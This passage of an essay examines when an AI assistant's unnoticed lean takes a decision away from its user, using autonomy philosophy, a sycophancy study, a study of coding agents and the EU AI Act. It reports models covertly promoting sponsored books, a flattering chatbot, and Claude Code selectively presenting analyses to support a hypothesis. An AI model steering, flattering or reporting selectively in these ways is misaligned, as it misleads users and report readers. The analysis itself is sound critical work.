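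## When unnoticed influence takes a decision away from the user

Warnings and forced pauses take up users' time, so it matters what is wrong with the influence they are meant to prevent. The wrong is obvious when a chatbot talks someone into buying a product that doesn't exist. It is less obvious in the case of the analysts studying the farming cooperative, who mostly ended up with the option their agent argued for, although every option was defensible. If they lost anything, it was control over the decision. A user has control when the outcome depends on her own aims and reasons, and she can see and change what settled it.

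### The argument

The case for saying that users lose control runs as follows:

1. A decision is a person's own only if it rests on aims and reasons she would still accept after learning what had influenced her.
2. Some users' decisions follow an assistant's lean, which may be arbitrary or may reflect a seller's money.
3. Those users don't know about the lean.

Therefore, those decisions aren't fully the users' own.

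The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a user might learn about the lean and not mind. The argument also needs the premise that these users would reject some of their aims or reasons if they knew about it, which will be true of only some people.

The traveller, for example, would reject her agent's price limit if she cared most about quiet. If she were on a strict budget, she would accept it, and the booking would be her own decision even though the agent never asked her. An analyst who learns that a coin flip decided which measure her agent recommended can still defend yield per hectare if she knows that the cooperative is short of land, but not if her only reason was the agent's recommendation.

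The first premise resembles the account of autonomy that *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses to explain the harm of online manipulation. On this account, autonomous people decide for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own. They needn't examine every motive, as long as they could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them. Hidden influence can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, or make them act for reasons that aren't their own.

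Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. An e-book assistant told to hide its sales pitch fits this definition well. The hotel agent doesn't, because nobody set the price limit in order to steer the traveller. The analysts' agent is a borderline case because the researchers deliberately hid its lean, but it is debatable whether giving someone one honest argument exploits a weakness.

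The argument above is broader, since it doesn't mention intention. Even an accident can take the decision away from the traveller, because she had asked the agent to act on her aims and it acted on a figure she never gave it. If a power cut took the Garden's website offline, she would miss that hotel too, but the agent would still be acting on her aims, and nobody would call this a loss of autonomy. Intention matters more for whether someone has wronged her than for whether her own aims settled the booking.

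### Good arguments and how they reach the user

TecnoAndroid objected to the analysts' trial, saying that a person who follows a sound argument hasn't given up her autonomy. Susser and colleagues would partly agree, because the analysts' agent offered reasons a person could evaluate. They call this persuasion and consider it almost always acceptable.

It hid why participants heard those reasons and not the ones for the other option. A recommendation gives people an argument, which they can check, and also tells them which option the adviser preferred. Suppose an analyst has no idea which measure of productivity would serve the cooperative better. If an impartial adviser picks the better measure 80% of the time, its recommendation should make her 80% confident. If the adviser picks by flipping a coin, she should stay at 50%, however good the argument sounds, because she would have heard an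 equally good one for the other measure. If she mistakes the second adviser for the first, she will be 80% confident when she should be at 50%.

How much control she loses depends on why she accepted the argument. If she compared it with what the cooperative needs, she decided at least partly for her own reasons. Those reasons played very little part if she accepted it because a capable agent had made the recommendation.

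*Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) describes a different account of autonomy, from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person acts autonomously if she can respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. The analysts could presumably have responded to the case for the other measure if someone had made it, so on this account they kept the ability to decide for themselves but had little occasion to use it.

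### No presentation is neutral

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", argue that influence is unavoidable. The order of a menu and the options already ticked on a form affect what people choose, so anyone who designs a menu or a form influences those choices. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that designers might as well use this power for good, for example by enrolling people in a pension plan by default or putting healthier food at eye level.

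An assistant is in a similar position, because it has to list some hotel first and describe each one in some way. Influence of this kind is present in every decision people make, so it can't always take the decision away from them.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral assistant, but the argument doesn't require one. A user can accept an order that isn't neutral once she knows where it came from. "Cheapest first" favours some hotels, but the traveller can see this and ask for "quietest first" instead. She would probably object to "highest commission first". A random order also affects what each person chooses, but it doesn't let anyone push all users towards the same hotel.

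Susser and colleagues judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit people's weaknesses or help to correct them. Nutrition labels are acceptable because they are visible and help shoppers make informed choices. Placing healthy food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work without people noticing. Susser and colleagues add that this doesn't make it wrong, because the benefits could outweigh the harm.

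On this view, one sentence about the price limit would fix most of the problem with the hotel booking. Disclosing word choices is less practical, since few travellers would want a note explaining why the agent called the Station "lively". But a link to the complaints about trams would let the traveller judge for herself.

### Standing by the choice afterwards

In the e-book experiment, about six in seven of the readers who had kept a book instead of taking a dollar still kept it after learning about the hidden sponsors. Those who still kept it seem to meet the first premise's condition, because they accepted the result after learning what had influenced them.

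However, the readers hadn't seen a fair description of the other books. A reader can sincerely stand by her choice of a mystery novel without knowing that she would have preferred the thriller the assistant made sound worse than it was.

A user can also stand by a choice that the assistant settled. Suppose researchers tell the analysts about the coin flips, and 90% of those who followed their agent stand by their choice, whichever option it was. The other 10% switch, and nobody who went against their agent switches. The flip rate would fall only from 72 percentage points to about 55, so the coin would still decide more than half of the choices. Nearly all the analysts would endorse their reasons, but those reasons wouldn't explain why they chose one option over the other.

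An analyst who would be equally happy with either measure probably hasn't lost much. But the cooperative's members might lose their advisory programme because of a method she accepted without much thought, and her satisfaction with the method doesn't show that it suits them.

In a better test, researchers would tell people about the lean, give them the best case for the other option, and let them choose again. They could then recalculate the flip rate. They would also need a group that heard both cases before making any choice, since people may stick with a choice simply because they have already made it.

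Klenk and Hancock, in a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, see a deeper problem with using endorsement as a test. If a person endorses her reasons, someone can always ask whether another influence shaped that endorsement, and so on without end. Almost nobody would count as autonomous if every step had to be free of manipulation. They conclude that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.

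Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations. A user named Cordula reflects on her goals with its help, stops seeing several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She endorses all of this, so she appears autonomous. Yet the app's influence over her life also seems illegitimate, and Klenk and Hancock say she seems manipulated.

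Susser and colleagues could reply that Cordula isn't manipulated, because much of the influence is open. She uses the app because she wants it to change her. But the app also follows its algorithm's criteria for good reasons, and she may not know what those are.

The regress is less of a problem for the argument about assistants, which concerns influences that someone could describe to the user. An analyst who learns about a coin flip can reconsider one decision without examining her whole upbringing. The regress matters more when an assistant has also shaped the values a user would use to judge its influence, as it might after months of giving that user relationship advice.

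Klenk and Hancock conclude from this that researchers need evidence of lost autonomy and can't infer it from manipulation alone. A high flip rate is part of that evidence, but it doesn't show what users would say if they knew about the lean.

### When advice improves a decision

A user with a one-sided assistant may still decide better than she would alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to flatter users and support what they already thought.

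The study's 1,510 participants, all in the United States, each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund or sharing money with a stranger. In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without a chat or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to be friendly and concise. A more flattering version also had instructions to help participants feel confident about their leaning.

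Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict how such a chatbot would affect people's choices, and 82% expected it to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart.

Without a chat, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

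With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. So flattery pushed people towards what they already thought, but the ordinary chatbot seems to have offset this by mentioning things they had overlooked. A person leaning towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the possible gains, so one sentence about the losses may affect her more than three about the gains.

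People's confidence was a poor guide to how much the chatbot had helped. They became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and even more confident after talking to the flattering one, although the flattering chatbot reduced errors by less.

Some of the narrowing may come from how the researchers measured it. Three tasks offered only two options, so even random changes of mind would bring the two groups closer together on those tasks. When the researchers used people's certainty about those choices instead, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. They also caution that flattery could do more harm in decisions closely tied to a person's identity or ego.

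The chatbot also leaned towards whatever each user already favoured, whereas the e-book assistant and the analysts' agent leaned the same way regardless of the user. The study's measure of polarisation can't distinguish balanced advice from a lean that is the same for everyone. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone a fifth of the way towards its own favourite answer, which is 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. Someone who starts at 20 moves to 32, and someone who starts at 80 stays there. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 60 to 48, because the chatbot has drawn one person towards its own view. On tasks with a correct answer, the fall in errors suggests that people were moving towards the truth, but there is no such evidence for decisions such as how much money to give a stranger.

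The results still weaken the claim that one-sided advice generally makes decisions worse. Advice can even increase a user's control. If she learns of a drawback she had overlooked and cares about it, she bases her decision on more of her own reasons.

But a good outcome doesn't show that she was in control. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the process of deciding, even when it is well meant. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better, and feels more strongly about choosing his own career.

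Few people feel that way about a hotel near a conference centre. The traveller handed over the booking because she wanted a room without spending her evening choosing one. If the agent finds her a better room than she would have found, she may reasonably consider that a fair trade. A user deciding whether to leave her job would have more reason to mind a hidden bias in an AI's advice, even if it led her to a job she liked.

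### Many users of one model

People also pick up the habits of human advisers. A statistician who always weights farms equally affects her own clients, but other statisticians have different habits. An AI model with the same habit could affect everyone who uses it. In the analysts' trial, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean.

Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask a different adviser how to measure productivity. Half the advisers favour yield per hectare and half favour yield per operating cost. If 86% of analysts follow their adviser, each measure ends up in about 500 studies. If all 1,000 instead ask one model that favours yield per hectare, 860 studies will use that measure. Each analyst has as much control as in the first case, but a reader may mistake the 860 studies for 860 independent judgements.

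Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this worry in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using the same data. Each agent carried out the whole analysis 20 times, from research plan to written conclusion, without human help or memory of earlier runs. Most comparisons used a random sample of 20 of the human teams.

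The agents tried many versions of the statistical analysis. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, each from a different version, compared with 18 for Codex and about 16 per human team. The agents' conclusions were similar to people's. Claude Code found that the evidence supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three of its 20, as did eight of 72 human teams.

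But Codex can try many methods within a run and still use similar methods from one run to the next. To measure how alike two versions of the analysis were, the researchers divided the number of choices they had in common by the number that appeared in either. A typical pair of Codex versions scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for a typical pair of human ones. On this measure, Codex's analyses were much more alike than the human ones, although the paper's abstract says that Codex matches human methodological diversity.

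Claude Code also scored about 0.45, which suggests as much variety as among the human teams. But its runs could still all lean the same way. If all 20 runs had tried the same 50 versions, most pairs of versions would still have differed, but every user would have received much the same report.

The agents had strong defaults for the main result, which is likely to get most of a user's attention. Researchers can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive. Claude Code's plans put both measures into the main analysis together, while Codex's kept them separate. None of the 342 sampled human versions used the two together as main measures. Both approaches are defensible, but if an analyst had left the choice to the agent, her method would have depended on which product she used. With Claude Code, she would have got an unusual approach without necessarily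 realising it.

These defaults seem to have made little difference here. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', and the most common result for all three was no clear effect. A shared default matters more when the answer depends on it, as in the invented example of the cooperative.

The same model can also favor different conclusions for different users. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy, neither agent's average estimates changed, and their conclusions changed no more than chance could explain. But when the researchers then told the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although the estimates hardly changed. Codex supported it in five, up from three.

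Claude Code often managed this by not including a rule in its plan for what would count as support. It could then call the same mixed estimates supportive. A user who gives such an instruction knows what she asked for, but the people who read her report may not. Comparing the estimates with those from an ordinary run wouldn't reveal much, so readers would have to check whether the conclusion followed from the estimates.

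### Developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat users' decisions. In the January 2026 version of its rules, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views. Claude may change people's minds through evidence and sound arguments, but not through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a user how it was influencing her, the constitution treats that as a warning sign, which is close to the first premise of the argument.

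The constitution also says that because Claude talks to a great many people, nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts. It also tells the assistant to weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the inconvenience of asking when a request is unclear.

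In the analyst's situation, both documents favour an agent that explains the arguments for each measure. Neither clearly covers an agent that writes the code for one measure because it didn't realise there was a choice.

The sales pitch concealed from the shopper conflicts more plainly with Anthropic's rules than with OpenAI's, because under OpenAI's a seller could argue that the agenda is its own and not the assistant's. Written rules also don't guarantee how models behave, and models from both companies promoted sponsored books in the e-book experiment.

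Rules about openness would help the hotel guest most. Anthropic tells Claude to volunteer information a user would probably want, which should include the price limit. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent might reasonably guess a limit without asking, because a wrong guess about one hotel usually does little harm.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

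Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and lending. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can override or disregard that output. The requirement was due to apply to most such systems in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

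Neither article would do much in the three cases:

| | Article 5: manipulation | Article 14: human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Honest arguments and no obvious significant harm, so probably not covered | Advising a cooperative isn't a listed high-risk use |
| Shopper | The concealed pitch may be deceptive, but an unsuitable e-book isn't significant harm | Shopping isn't a listed high-risk use |
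| Hotel guest | No manipulative technique and little harm | Booking a hotel isn't a listed high-risk use |

The harm requirement keeps Article 5 from banning ordinary salesmanship, but the article could still cover an assistant that used the same methods to sell risky investments to people who couldn't afford the losses. The e-book shopper would get more help from EU consumer law, which restricts hidden advertising.

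Article 14 would apply if an employer used an AI system to rank job applicants. But making a recruiter aware of automation bias may not help much, since warnings and training did little for most people in the experiments. Awareness would help even less if the system favored one of two equally good candidates, since neither choice would be a mistake.
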